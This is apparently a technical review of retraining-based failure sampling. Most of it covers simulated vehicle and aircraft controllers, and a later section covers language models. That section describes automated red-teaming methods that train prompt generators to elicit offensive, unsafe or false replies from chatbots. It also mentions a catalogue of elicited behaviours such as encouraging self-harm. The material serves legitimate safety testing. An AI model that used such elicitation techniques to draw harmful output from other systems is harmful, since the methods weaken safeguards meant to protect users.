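Let f(s) be the density of robustness s among cases drawn from p₀. Among the cases that share a given robustness s, the reference distribution becomes

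p₀(x | s) = p₀(x)/f(s).

A perfect network draws from exactly this distribution when the tester requests s. If the tester picks targets with some density h(s), the generator as a whole produces a case x of robustness s with probability

q(x) = h(s) · p₀(x)/f(s),

and the importance weight is p₀(x)/q(x) = f(s)/h(s). The weight depends on the robustness and on nothing else about the case. Any two cases with the same robustness have the same weight, so within one robustness level the weights cancel and an unweighted fit is correct.

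In the invented autopilot, left errors cause four times as many crashes as right errors. Suppose every crash has the same robustness and the tester requests crashes half the time. The samples then contain 40% left errors and 10% right errors. Crashes are overrepresented, but the ratio among them is still four to one, and a network trained on these samples learns that ratio.

The same reasoning applies to the other steps of the loop. Filtering by a threshold removes entire robustness levels and leaves the rest unchanged. Pooling several rounds mixes datasets that differ in how common each level is but not in what each level contains.

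The failure distribution includes every robustness level below r_fail in its true proportion, but even with conditioning, the loop never learns those proportions. In the toy problem, true failures lie 0.15 below the failure level on average, while a perfect network conditioned on a robustness of exactly zero would generate only cases at the edge of failure. This problem disappears if all failures have the same robustness, as when robustness is the distance between two vehicles and a crash means zero. Conditioning also doesn't provide an estimate of p, because the weight f(s)/h(s) contains the unknown f(s). All the failure probabilities that Delecki and colleagues report come from random testing.

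### Where the argument breaks

It assumes a perfect network, and the training data makes errors hard to correct. A first batch of 10,000 cases from p₀ contains, on average, about two failures for the pendulum problem described below, one for the F-16 and 0.006 for the lander, so the network generated nearly every failure in the dataset. If the network gets the proportions within a level slightly wrong, the next version learns from those wrong proportions, and training never compares them with p₀.

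Suppose the network slightly underproduces left errors, so that each round multiplies the ratio of left to right errors by 0.9. If each version learned only from the output of the last one, eight rounds would turn an 80–20 split into 63–37. Keeping old data slows the drift because earlier, less distorted samples stay in the training set, but it can't reverse the drift at levels that never had genuine samples.

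Missed targets are another source of error. A case with a robustness of 0.2 may have been generated because the tester requested 0.2, or because the tester requested 0.5 and the network overshot. The overshooting cases need not follow p₀(x | 0.2), but the network is trained on both kinds.

The argument also assumes that the same test case always has the same result. Delecki and colleagues make this assumption by treating the disturbances as the only source of randomness. Without it, even a network that fits its training samples perfectly drifts away from the true distribution of failures. For example, if two sensor errors are equally likely, but one always causes a crash and the other does so only half the time, the true ratio among crashes is two to one. The network learns this ratio in the first fit, and the generator then proposes the two errors at two to one. Because the second error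 still causes a crash only half the time, the new crashes come out at four to one, and the next round gives eight to one. Each round multiplies the ratio by the errors' relative chances of causing a crash, so the generator gradually concentrates on the errors that cause one most reliably.

### Five test problems

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on the toy problem and four simulated controllers. The table uses the exact probability for the toy problem and random testing for the controllers.

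| Problem | Numbers per test case | Failure | Failure probability | Training runs | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 2 | both limits exceeded | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 50,000 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 100 | tilts more than 30° | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 50,000 | 0.5 |
| Intersection | 96 | cars come within 0.06 units | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | 0.5 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | lands off the pad | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 0.5 |
| F-16 | 1,200 | hits the ground | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | 0.3 |

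The test cases for the pendulum are random twists applied at 100 moments. For the intersection, they are errors in a self-driving car's measurements of one other vehicle's position and speed. For the lander, they are errors in its measured position and tilt. Each round used 10,000 runs, so the budgets allowed five or ten rounds. The ideal loop would need 13 rounds for the pendulum and 21 for the lander. Only the F-16 budget was large enough for the ideal loop, so DiFS had to skip levels on the other four problems.

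All methods had the same number of runs and five random seeds. One comparison method was the cross-entropy method with a mixture of two Gaussians as the generator, which could in principle represent two failure types.

The other was adaptive stress testing, which searches with reinforcement learning. An agent watches the simulation and chooses the disturbance at each moment. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) give the reward they used in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. At each step, the agent receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so less likely disturbances are penalized more. A run that ends without a failure receives a fixed penalty, plus one that grows with the distance by which the vehicles missed each other. In a run that ends in failure, the rewards add up to roughly ln p₀(x), so the best possible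 strategy is to produce the single most likely failure every time, and finding a second failure type earns no extra reward.

These are the results, averaged over the seeds:

| Problem | Method | Density | Coverage | Failure rate of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | DiFS | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.896 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.636 | 0.257 | 0.182 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.501 | 0.108 | 0.868 |
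| Pendulum | DiFS | 0.872 | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.599 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.578 | 0.116 | 0.337 |
| Intersection | DiFS | 0.907 | 0.879 | 0.568 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.746 | 0.064 | 0.877 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.367 | 0.049 | 0.851 |
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 0.653 | 0.876 | 0.667 |
| | Cross-entropy | – | – | 0 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.113 | 0.031 | 0.912 |
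| F-16 | DiFS | 0.886 | 0.981 | 0.687 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.742 | 0.341 | 0.424 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.156 | 0.002 | 0.410 |

DiFS has the best density and coverage on every problem, but it does not always have the highest failure rate. Both competitors caused failures more often than DiFS at the intersection, and adaptive stress testing also did so on the lander.

The lander example shows how misleading the failure rate alone can be. Adaptive stress testing made the lander miss its pad in 91% of runs, compared with 67% for DiFS, but its failures came near only 31 of the 1,000 genuine ones, while those from DiFS came near 876. The stress-testing agent had found one way to make the lander fail and repeated it, and that way may not even be typical. When a test case consists of 400 independent Gaussian errors, the most likely failing sequence is a smooth offset just large enough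 to push the lander off course, whereas real sensor errors almost always include jitter.

A coverage of 0.98 is about what a perfect generator would score. If the generator matched the failure distribution perfectly, and there were equally many true and generated failures, the neighbourhood of a true failure would contain no generated sample only when its five nearest points were all true failures. This happens with probability (1/2)⁵, or 3%, which gives a coverage of about 0.97. DiFS therefore scores about as well as a perfect generator would on the toy problem and the F-16. On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method scored 0.473, about what we would expect from a generator that only topples it to one side.

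The competing methods were also erratic. On the F-16, adaptive stress testing had a failure rate of 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.49 across only five seeds, which suggests it worked almost perfectly on some seeds and not at all on others. The standard deviation for DiFS was 0.035.

There is less evidence that DiFS finds separate failure types. Delecki and colleagues looked for clusters among the disturbances and found two each for the pendulum and the lander, but only one each for the intersection and the F-16. High coverage on the intersection and the F-16 therefore means that the generator reproduced the spread within a single type. The toy problem was designed to have two types. Like the pendulum's, they are mirror images and equally likely, which is the easiest case for keeping both. None of these results shows whether DiFS would keep a type that is a hundred times rarer than another.

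Training took 7.2 hours for the lander and 7.6 for the F-16 on a machine with one graphics card. For the lander, 100,000 random runs would on average have found 0.06 failures, so the training was clearly worthwhile. The case for training is weaker for the F-16, where 100,000 random runs would have found about 11 crashes. A tester who only wants to see a few crashes would do better with random testing. DiFS is worth training when the tester needs hundreds of crashes or wants a generator to reuse.

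### Random starting positions

DiFS assumes that every run starts in the same situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* drops this assumption for a self-driving car at a four-way intersection. The starting positions and speeds of the car and one other vehicle vary between runs, and the network also takes them as input. The other vehicle also drives somewhat randomly. Robustness is the smallest distance between the two vehicles, and only a collision counts as a failure. The elite fraction is 0.1.

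The researchers trained a separate model for each of the four roads the other vehicle can arrive from. To get at least a thousand collisions for each road, they ran about 770 million random simulations over three weeks, 707 million of them for the south road alone. They set the sensor noise to produce a workable number of failures, so the failure probabilities reflect that choice more than the noise of any real sensor.

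| Road | Failure probability | Diffusion: failure rate | Diffusion: density, coverage | Cross-entropy: failure rate | Cross-entropy: density, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.3% | 0.90, 0.80 | 0% | – |
| West | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.94% | 0.87, 0.43 | 0.69% | 0.77, 0.24 |
| East | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.60% | 0.89, 0.78 | 1.38% | 0.64, 0.38 |
| North | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.48% | 0.96, 0.90 | 1.30% | 0.67, 0.48 |

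Of the four roads, the generator helps most on the south, where collisions are rarest. It makes them about 150,000 times more common there, compared with about 430 times on the west road, 170 times on the east and only six times on the north. The cross-entropy method did better on the north road, making collisions 17 times more common.

The north road has the best density and coverage in the table, but this is less impressive than it looks because both measures consider only the generated cases that fail. Random testing would score almost perfectly on both, since its failures follow the failure distribution by definition. A generator that has moved only a little from p₀ keeps most of that accuracy. High density and coverage are informative only when the failure rate is also high, as it is for the south road and the DiFS problems.

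Apart from the south road, these failure rates are far below the 57% to 90% that DiFS achieved. One reason is that the loop seems to have stopped before the threshold reached zero. It also ends if the threshold stops falling. If the threshold had reached zero, at least a tenth of the samples in that round would have been collisions. On three of the roads, only 0.5% to 1.6% of the trained generator's samples are collisions, so the thresholds almost certainly levelled off among near misses. The number of rounds also suggests this. The ideal loop would take six rounds for the south road, and training took about five. For the north road, the ideal loop would take four, but training took 30 rounds and 90 hours.

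There are several possible explanations for the stalling:

- The network has to handle many starting situations at once, and some of them may leave little chance of a collision.
- Each round drew 256 cases, according to the published algorithm, compared with 10,000 for DiFS. A tenth of 256 is about 26 new elites.
- The other vehicle behaves randomly, so an error sequence that caused a collision once may not do so again. This limits the failure rate of even a perfect generator, and also breaks the argument for leaving out importance weights.
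- A collision is harder to cause than an approach to within 0.06 units, which was enough for failure in the DiFS version of the intersection.

The studies don't vary these factors one at a time, so it's hard to say which matters most. The random driving can't be the whole explanation, because it was also present on the south road. The researchers suggest a trade-off, where a generator that tries more varied errors wastes more runs on safe cases. That may explain part of the gap, but DiFS had both high coverage and a high failure rate.

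Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, trained a separate model for each of four roads. They had first tried a single model for all four, but north-road failures quickly dominated the training data at the expense of the others. A generator that matched the true failure distribution would also produce mostly north-road collisions, because if the other vehicle is equally likely to come from any road, 87% of all collisions happen on the north road and 0.2% on the south. A tester who wants to know about every kind of collision therefore has to separate the kinds in advance, which requires knowing what they are.

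### Making the generator fast

The diffusion models in the driving studies are slow because they take 1,000 steps to generate a sample. Wang and colleagues wanted a generator fast enough for a car to use while driving, so they trained a second network to do the same job in one step. This is called distillation. The original model is called the teacher, and the new one is called the student.

They drew 200,000 samples from each teacher. The student first went through the same retraining loop as its teacher, then learned to reconstruct the teacher's samples from noisy versions. In the last stage, they trained a third network to distinguish the student's reconstructions from the teacher's samples, while training the student to make that network misclassify them and to stay close to what the teacher would have produced. The process took about 36 hours per road. Generating 1,000 samples then took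 0.28 seconds instead of 24.98, about 89 times faster.

| Road | Failure rate, teacher → student | Density, teacher → student | Coverage, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 21.3% → 26.7% | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| West | 0.94% → 1.40% | 0.87 → 0.72 | 0.43 → 0.31 |
| East | 1.60% → 1.64% | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.58 |
| North | 0.48% → 2.32% | 0.96 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.20 |

The student fails more often than its teacher on every road and covers less. Wang and colleagues describe the sampling quality as comparable, which is fair for the south road, but on the north road the student lost more than three quarters of its teacher's coverage. They suggest that the student may concentrate on a smaller set of the most likely failures.

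They then built a controller around the students. At each step, it generates 200 sequences of sensor errors, simulates the outcome of each, and keeps the 40 most dangerous. It plans a route that stays as far as possible from every position the other vehicle could occupy in those 40 simulations. In 130,000 simulated crossings, this controller crashed 11 times, compared with 29 for the standard one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). But the standard controller only adjusts its speed from moment to moment and doesn't plan ahead, so some of the gain may come from planning rather than from the failure samples. Both controllers were also very slow, and failed to reach their destination within the time limit in about 86% of crossings.

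### A commercial truck

All of these systems are fairly simple controllers in simple simulators. In 2026, Warner and colleagues, several of whom worked at the trucking company Torc Robotics, tried DiFS and adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck in a detailed simulator. (A different 2026 method, *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, steers a diffusion model towards failures with a learned score instead of retraining it on elites.)

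Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the test case is a sequence of errors in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Warner and colleagues let these errors grow with distance, up to what a sensor specification might allow, instead of measuring a real sensor's errors. They reason that any sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe as the simulation.

Random testing found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts the failure probability below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. The truck's software was far more reliable than a textbook driving model, a standard academic baseline that crashed in 40% of random runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and DiFS in 3.1%. Each collision cost 2 cents in computing with adaptive stress testing and 52 cents with DiFS.

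The low rate for DiFS is unsurprising because it had so little training. It went through only two batches of 500 runs, keeping the lowest 30% each time. Even if both rounds had worked ideally, they would have reached only the worst 9% of ordinary cases. The simulator's speed limited the training. The 1,000 training runs took 13 hours, and at that speed the 100,000 runs that DiFS had for the lander would take 54 days.

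The DiFS collisions were far more realistic than those from adaptive stress testing, with an average log-probability of −1,491 compared with −2,870. Warner and colleagues considered the DiFS collisions comparable to ordinary random noise. Adaptive stress testing rewards likely failures, so in theory it should find the most likely one, but its agent found much less likely ones. The agent pushed the perceived position to the right before pushing it to the left, although only the leftward error was needed for a collision. Adaptive stress testing was also sensitive to its settings. In an earlier round of tuning, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the share of training runs that ended in collision from 96% to 3%.

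Warner and colleagues also conclude that the DiFS failures are more diverse, but they base this on nine collisions. Nobody can calculate density or coverage for the truck because there are no genuine failures to compare with, and nine cases are too few to show how many ways of failing the generator missed. In four of the collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to mistakes by the planning software.

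The repetitive failures from adaptive stress testing were useful for diagnosis. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 of them into three clusters and calculated one representative error sequence for each. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried, including similar ones the agent had not trained on. After changing the software, an engineer can replay such a sequence to see whether the fault is gone.

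## Finding and counting rare errors of language models

When the system under test is a language model, a test case can be a prompt, and the generator can be a second language model that writes prompts. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried a single round of retraining on failures. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They also used Gopher as the generator, by having it continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model classified about 3.7% of the answers as offensive. The researchers then fine-tuned the generator on 90% of the 18,444 questions that had drawn offensive answers, weighting them equally.

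| Generator | Offensive answers | Offensive questions | Three-word sequences that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Original, with five examples in its prompt | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuned on failures | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |

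Fine-tuning more than doubled the failure rate and made the questions more alike. Showing the generator five earlier questions, chosen mostly from the failures, worked almost as well without any training and reduced their variety less. Reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned generator further, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive answers and penalising it for moving away from its starting point. With the weakest penalty, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

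In the ideal loop, a generator fitted to failures produces only failures, so 8.7% looks low. One reason may be that the chatbot picks its words partly at random, so a question that fails once may pass the next time. Suppose question x fails with probability h(x). It then enters the training data in proportion to p₀(x)·h(x), and fails again with probability h(x). Even after a perfect fit, the new failure rate is only

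(average of h²)/(average of h),

with both averages taken over p₀. If every question had the same 3.7% chance of an offensive answer, retraining would change nothing. If 3.7% of questions always failed and the rest never did, it would reach 100%. The result of 8.7% suggests that many offensive answers were bad luck on ordinary questions, though light training may also explain it, since Perez and colleagues went through the data only once to preserve variety.

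### Retraining over several rounds

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, retrain a prompt generator several times. The generator takes a description of a target reply, such as an exact text or a common misconception, and writes a prompt meant to produce it. The researchers first collect a model's replies to ordinary prompts and train the generator to predict the prompt from the reply. In each later round, the generator writes several prompts for the same target. The researchers compare these in pairs and train the generator to favour the one that makes the target reply more probable. Like the cross-entropy method, this selects prompts by rank, but it ranks each prompt only against others for the same target.

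They tried this on 4,096 target texts with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as the system under test. One round made the prompts more effective but monotonous. Their entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 0.90 to 0.40, and many of them simply asked the model to repeat the target text. For the next rounds, Li and colleagues changed the score to

ln P(target | prompt) − 0.5 · ln q_prev(prompt | target),

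where q_prev is the average of the generators trained so far. Prompts that earlier generators would often write have a high q_prev and lose points. In the second round, entropy jumped to 2.58 and the prompts became less effective. By the fourth, they were nearly as effective as after the first, with an entropy of 1.09. Choosing at random among all four generators gave an entropy of 1.43, and the best prompts from this mixture beat the best from any single generator.

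The full training objective has one coefficient for variety, β₁, and another for natural wording, β₂. The generator that maximises it is

q(x) ∝ P(target | x)^(1/β₁) · p₀(x)^(β₂/β₁),

where p₀(x) is the probability that the language model under test assigns to the prompt. Li and colleagues point out that setting both coefficients to 1 gives the posterior distribution of prompts given the target, which is the failure distribution under another name. But in this experiment they used 0.6 and 0.1, which makes the exponent of p₀ one sixth. If two prompts are equally effective and one is a thousand times more likely in ordinary text, the generator should produce it only about three times as often. This is good for finding unusual failures, but the samples say little about how often each failure would occur in practice.

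They also searched for false statements, using 3,600 targets based on wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For each target, they took the best of 25 prompts and checked whether the reply supported the misconception. The search succeeded for 81.7% of targets after the initial training, 83.7% after one round of comparisons, and 85.2% with the mixture, so nearly all the success came from the initial training. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds raised the figure to 93%, but some of that gain comes from having three times as many tries. The 8B model also judged its own replies, and some successes are debatable, such as one where the prompt described being bitten by a vampire and the model continued the story.

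Other searches direct the prompt writer differently. *ASTPrompter* (2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models, training a prompt writer to elicit unsafe replies using likely wording. *ProEval* (2026) steers its question writer, Gemini 3 Pro, with an active search instead of retraining it. In mathematics, this found significantly more failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash than random generation did, although some may be mistakes in the questions. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) is a public catalogue of more than 1,300 behaviour patterns that automated searches elicited from open-weight models, ranging from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. A catalogue like this shows that the failures exist, but a developer deciding what to fix first would also want to know how often they happen.

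### Counting errors on templated questions

Counting failures requires a reference distribution, and open-ended prompts have no obvious one. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by generating school mathematics questions from templates. In one template, somebody mixes teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio to make a drink, and the model must calculate the amount of sugar from the total. The template has 3 names, 3 drinks, 15 values for each side of the ratio and 50 for the total, giving 101,250 questions. All are equally likely under p₀, and a formula gives the correct answer. The study uses nine templates with roughly 100,000 questions each and tests three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

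The system under test is not a single run of the model. The tester asks each question K times, where K is between 4 and 24, and takes the most common answer. A wrong majority or a tie counts as a failure. Voting removes most accidental errors but keeps the repeatable ones. Suppose a model makes the same mistake every time it goes wrong on a question:

| Chance of a wrong answer in one run | Chance of failure, 4 votes | Chance of failure, 16 votes |
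|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 82% | 86% |

In one question, a coastal mist covers 4 miles of a city in 33 minutes, and the model has to say how long it takes to cover 28 miles. The correct answer is 231 minutes, but Qwen answered 229.5 in five of eight runs because it miscalculated 8.25 × 28. A majority vote over Qwen's answers would therefore usually be wrong.

The failures that remain are concentrated on a few inputs. In 86% of Qwen's failures on the sugar question, the ratio has one cup of water. Qwen often converts this cup to teaspoons, which the question doesn't ask for. In a question about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involve the fraction 2/7. It calculates 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a question about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures involve a field of 35 hectares or square yards. If failures were spread evenly across inputs, these values would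 account for 7%, 3% and 11% of them, respectively.

### The algorithm

The generator is a separate table of probabilities for each blank in the template. It draws each value independently, so the probability of a question is the product of the probabilities of its values. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with every value equally likely.
2. Draw N questions, where N is between 500 and 100,000, and take a majority vote on each.
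3. Keep all the failures as elites. If there are none, leave the generator unchanged and go back to step 2 for the next round.
4. Give each failure its importance weight, p₀/q. For every blank, calculate the weighted share of failures that contain each value.
5. Set the new probabilities to 10% of these shares plus 90% of the old probabilities.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until ten rounds are complete.
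7. Mix the final generator with the reference distribution, draw a sample of up to a million questions from the mixture, and estimate the failure probability with a 99% confidence interval.

Step 4 is the weighted update of the cross-entropy method. In the sugar question, one cup of water starts with a probability of 6.7%. If 86% of the weighted failures contain it, its probability rises to 14.6% after the first round and about 58% after the tenth. As the generator samples one cup more often, one cup also becomes more common among the raw failures, but the weights cancel this increase, so the target stays at 86%.

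A vote is either right or wrong, so there are no near misses to rank, and the method has no elite fraction or rising threshold. It therefore can't gradually move towards a failure too rare to appear in the early samples, and the tester needs about 1/p questions just to see the first failure. After that, retraining can reduce the number of questions needed for a precise estimate.

### Bounding the weights

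Smoothing keeps at least 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of each value's starting probability. But in a question with six blanks, all six values can have become less likely, so the question's importance weight can reach 1/0.35⁶, or more than 500. A single failure with that weight could dominate the estimate.

The defensive mixture in step 7 prevents this. If a share λ of the questions comes from p₀ and the rest from the trained generator q, the weight of any question is

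p₀(x)/[(1 − λ)·q(x) + λ·p₀(x)] ≤ 1/λ,

because the denominator is at least λ·p₀(x). The bound also limits the damage from a badly trained generator. The variance of the estimate is at most 1/λ times the variance under random testing, apart from a negligible term, so with λ = 0.5 the tester needs at most twice as many questions in the final sample. The price of a large λ is that more questions come from the ordinary distribution, where failures are rare. Kim and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and found fairly similar results.

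### How much the method saves

Compared with random testing, the trained generator mostly gives modest savings in the number of questions needed for an equally narrow confidence interval. With λ = 0.1, the study lists 52 of these savings, one for each combination of model, template and number of votes that produced failures.

| Saving | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tenfold or more | 6 |
| Fivefold to tenfold | 6 |
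| Twofold to fivefold | 22 |
| Less than twofold | 18 |

The median is just under threefold, the highest is 156-fold, and in two cases the trained generator did slightly worse than random testing.

It may seem surprising that savings are so small when one value accounts for more than 80% of failures. The reason is the failures outside the pattern. Suppose a pattern covers a share s of all questions and a share c of the failures, and the tester draws a share a of the sample from inside it. Failures inside have weight s/a, and failures outside have weight (1 − s)/(1 − a). For rare failures, the number of questions needed, relative to random testing, is

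c·s/a + (1 − c)(1 − s)/(1 − a).

Choosing the best a gives a saving of

1/[√(cs) + √((1 − c)(1 − s))]².

| Pattern | Share of questions | Share of failures | Best saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: one cup of water | 1/15 | 86% | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss: fraction 2/7 | 1/31 | 82% | 3.0 |
| Gemini: field of 35 | 1/9 | 81% | 2.0 |

However narrow a pattern is, the saving can't exceed about 1/(1 − c), which is 7 when the pattern contains 86% of failures, so the biggest savings require almost all failures to fit one pattern. The actual generator can do somewhat better than the table because it adjusts every blank at once.

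This also explains the 156-fold saving for Gemini on the harvest question with 16 votes. With eight votes, the saving was 2.8-fold. Gemini's main problem is the product 35 × 43, and only one question in 540 contains both numbers. Kim and colleagues publish the distance between the distribution of failures and an even spread, from which one can calculate how many failures contain each number. With eight votes, at most 76% contain both, and the formula allows a 3.7-fold saving. With 16 votes, one of their tables implies that about 98.6% contain both, and another implies that practically all do. The first figure would allow a saving of about 39-fold and the second 540-fold, so a difference of one or two failures in a hundred changes the possible saving by more than a factor of ten.

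The headline saving of 156-fold is probably fragile for the same reason. In a separate table of failure probabilities, the confidence interval for this case, based on a million questions, implies a saving of only 34-fold. The same calculation comes within a factor of 2.2 of the published saving in each of the other 16 cases with the most votes. The published saving for the harvest question is also lower at other settings, about 85-fold with λ at 0.3 and 83-fold with λ at 0.5. These savings are all large, but a tester shouldn't expect to get 156-fold.

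The study's way of counting questions also makes the method look more efficient. It reuses the questions from the ten training rounds in the final estimate, so it counts only the larger of the training sample and the final sample. A tester who had to draw the two separately would need to count both, which could cut the savings by up to half. In that case, many of the twofold savings would disappear.

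### How far to trust the estimates

To check the confidence intervals, Kim and colleagues repeated each estimate 100 times and counted how often the 99% interval contained the true value. They calculated savings only for settings where it did so at least 98 times. This check is useful, but with only 100 repeats it can miss small problems. Intervals that contained the true value only 96% of the time would still pass about 23% of the time. A tester who runs the method once on a new model can't make this check.

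The "true value" in the check comes from stored answers. Running the models afresh for every sample would have taken too much compute, so the researchers collected 16 answers per question from Qwen, 32 from Gemini and 40 from gpt-oss, and simulated each vote by drawing from these at random. The check shows that the method recovers the failure rate of the stored answers. That rate may differ from the model's own if 16 to 40 answers per question don't represent its behaviour well.

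Building the store also meant asking every question in each template. For question sets this small, a tester could ask them all and skip the search. Asking fewer questions would be useful for templates with many more combinations, if failures in them are just as concentrated.

The measure of concentration is less reliable when failures are rare. For gpt-oss, failures on a question about fish have a distance of 0.93 from an even spread, where 0 means perfectly even. But the estimated failure rate corresponds to only about 15 failing questions, and 15 failures scattered at random over 30 values would give a distance of about 0.6. The saving in this case was 3.6-fold.

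With 16 votes, the estimated failure probabilities differ widely between models:

| Question | Qwen | gpt-oss | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of fish | 0.061% | 0.025% | 0.033% |
| Dice | 7.2% | 2.6% | 0.34% |
| Popcorn | 4.5% | 0.37% | 2.6% |
| Fruit harvest | 0.31% | none seen | 0.095% |
| Juggling | 0.11% | 0.052% | none seen |
| Objects on trays | none seen | 0.16% | none seen |

Kim and colleagues emphasise the first row, where all three models are more than 99.9% accurate but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. The other rows show that no model is the most reliable overall. Gpt-oss does best on popcorn and worst on trays, and Qwen's failure rate on the dice question is over 100 times its rate on the fish question. A developer choosing between these models would need results for the kind of question users ask.

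The study leaves out nine of the 27 model–template pairs because the models made no errors on them. Those are the most reliable pairs, where a better method than random testing would be most valuable. The lowest failure probability it estimates is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, or 99.983% accuracy, well short of the five nines (99.999%) in its title. For pairs with no failures, it reports an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, which assumes a million independent votes. But for Qwen with 16 votes, the stored answers contain only one independent vote per question, or about 100,000 in total, which supports a bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵.

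### From templates to open-ended prompts

Kim and colleagues retrain a simple distribution, not a neural network. Their generator for the sugar question has only 86 probabilities, so a few dozen failures are enough to adjust it. Its q(x) is also exact, so the importance weights are easy to calculate. But the generator can't represent combinations. Suppose a model fails only on 35 × 43 and 45 × 47. A generator that draws the two numbers independently will also propose 35 × 47 and 45 × 43, so half of its questions are wasted. With ten such pairs and no repeated numbers, 90% are wasted. A neural generator could learn which pairs of numbers cause failures.

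Open-ended prompts are even harder because they have no list of blanks to fill and usually no formula for the correct answer. A language model can generate them, but importance weights are less stable for long texts than for a few blanks. The template study supports the idea that errors cluster, at least for small models doing arithmetic. It doesn't show that a retrained generator could count errors across everything a user might type, and a search limited to templates can only find failures on prompts that the templates can produce.

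Several recent methods do estimate failure probabilities with language models, but for a narrower problem. They fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a bad reply, so the model's own output probabilities serve as p₀. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified copy of the model as the generator. It adjusts the copy's weights by gradient descent on a smooth stand-in for the failure, rather than by selecting elites, so training can begin before any failure has appeared. A penalty limits how far the copy departs from the original at each token, and the penalty's strength depends on the effective sample size.

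Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 rare events, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the simplest type of event, whether particular tokens appear in the output, and for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than random sampling, even counting the training it requires. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but not to compare two similar models. They also found that reinforcing outputs the model has already produced, the principle behind retraining on the highest-scoring samples, can fail where their gradient method works.

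*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, samples from that version, and corrects for the change with importance weights. According to Yang and colleagues, this reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful replies with probabilities around 10⁻⁴, but it requires existing examples of the harmful behaviour. The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues resembles multilevel splitting and does not train a generator. It samples only from the original model, pausing at intervals to estimate from the model's internal activations which unfinished replies are most likely to end in failure. Those replies then get a larger share of the remaining samples.

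## What has been proved about convergence

The ideal loop makes rare failures common within a few rounds, but it requires unlimited samples and exact fits. The proved results about retraining loops differ in what they guarantee. Some guarantee that the average score rises, others that the generator approaches the failure distribution, and others only that the search eventually finds one failure. The last guarantee is enough for a tester who wants a single crash, but it is little use for estimating how often crashes happen.

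### Raising the average score

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when people pick their favourite outputs of a generative model and developers train the next model on the picks. Their main example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures per request. The same mathematics describes a tester who picks test cases by score. The picking follows a K-choice rule:

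1. Draw K cases from the current generator.
2. Pick one of them at random, where case xₖ has probability e^S(xₖ) / [e^S(x₁) + … + e^S(x_K)].
3. Repeat this many times, and fit the next generator to the winners.

If one of two cases scores 1 higher than the other, it wins 73% of the time. The scale of the scores therefore matters, whereas the cross-entropy method uses only their ranking. Multiplying every score by a large number makes the best of the K cases win almost every time, and the rule then behaves much like elite selection with ρ = 1/K.

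With unlimited winners and an exact fit, the new generator's probability for a case x is the old probability multiplied by

H(x) = the average of K·e^S(x) / [e^S(x) + the sum of e^S over K − 1 random rivals].

The factor H(x) is always below K, so picking one case out of four (K = 4) cannot make any case more than four times as likely in one round. As K grows, H(x) approaches e^S(x) divided by the generator's average of e^S.

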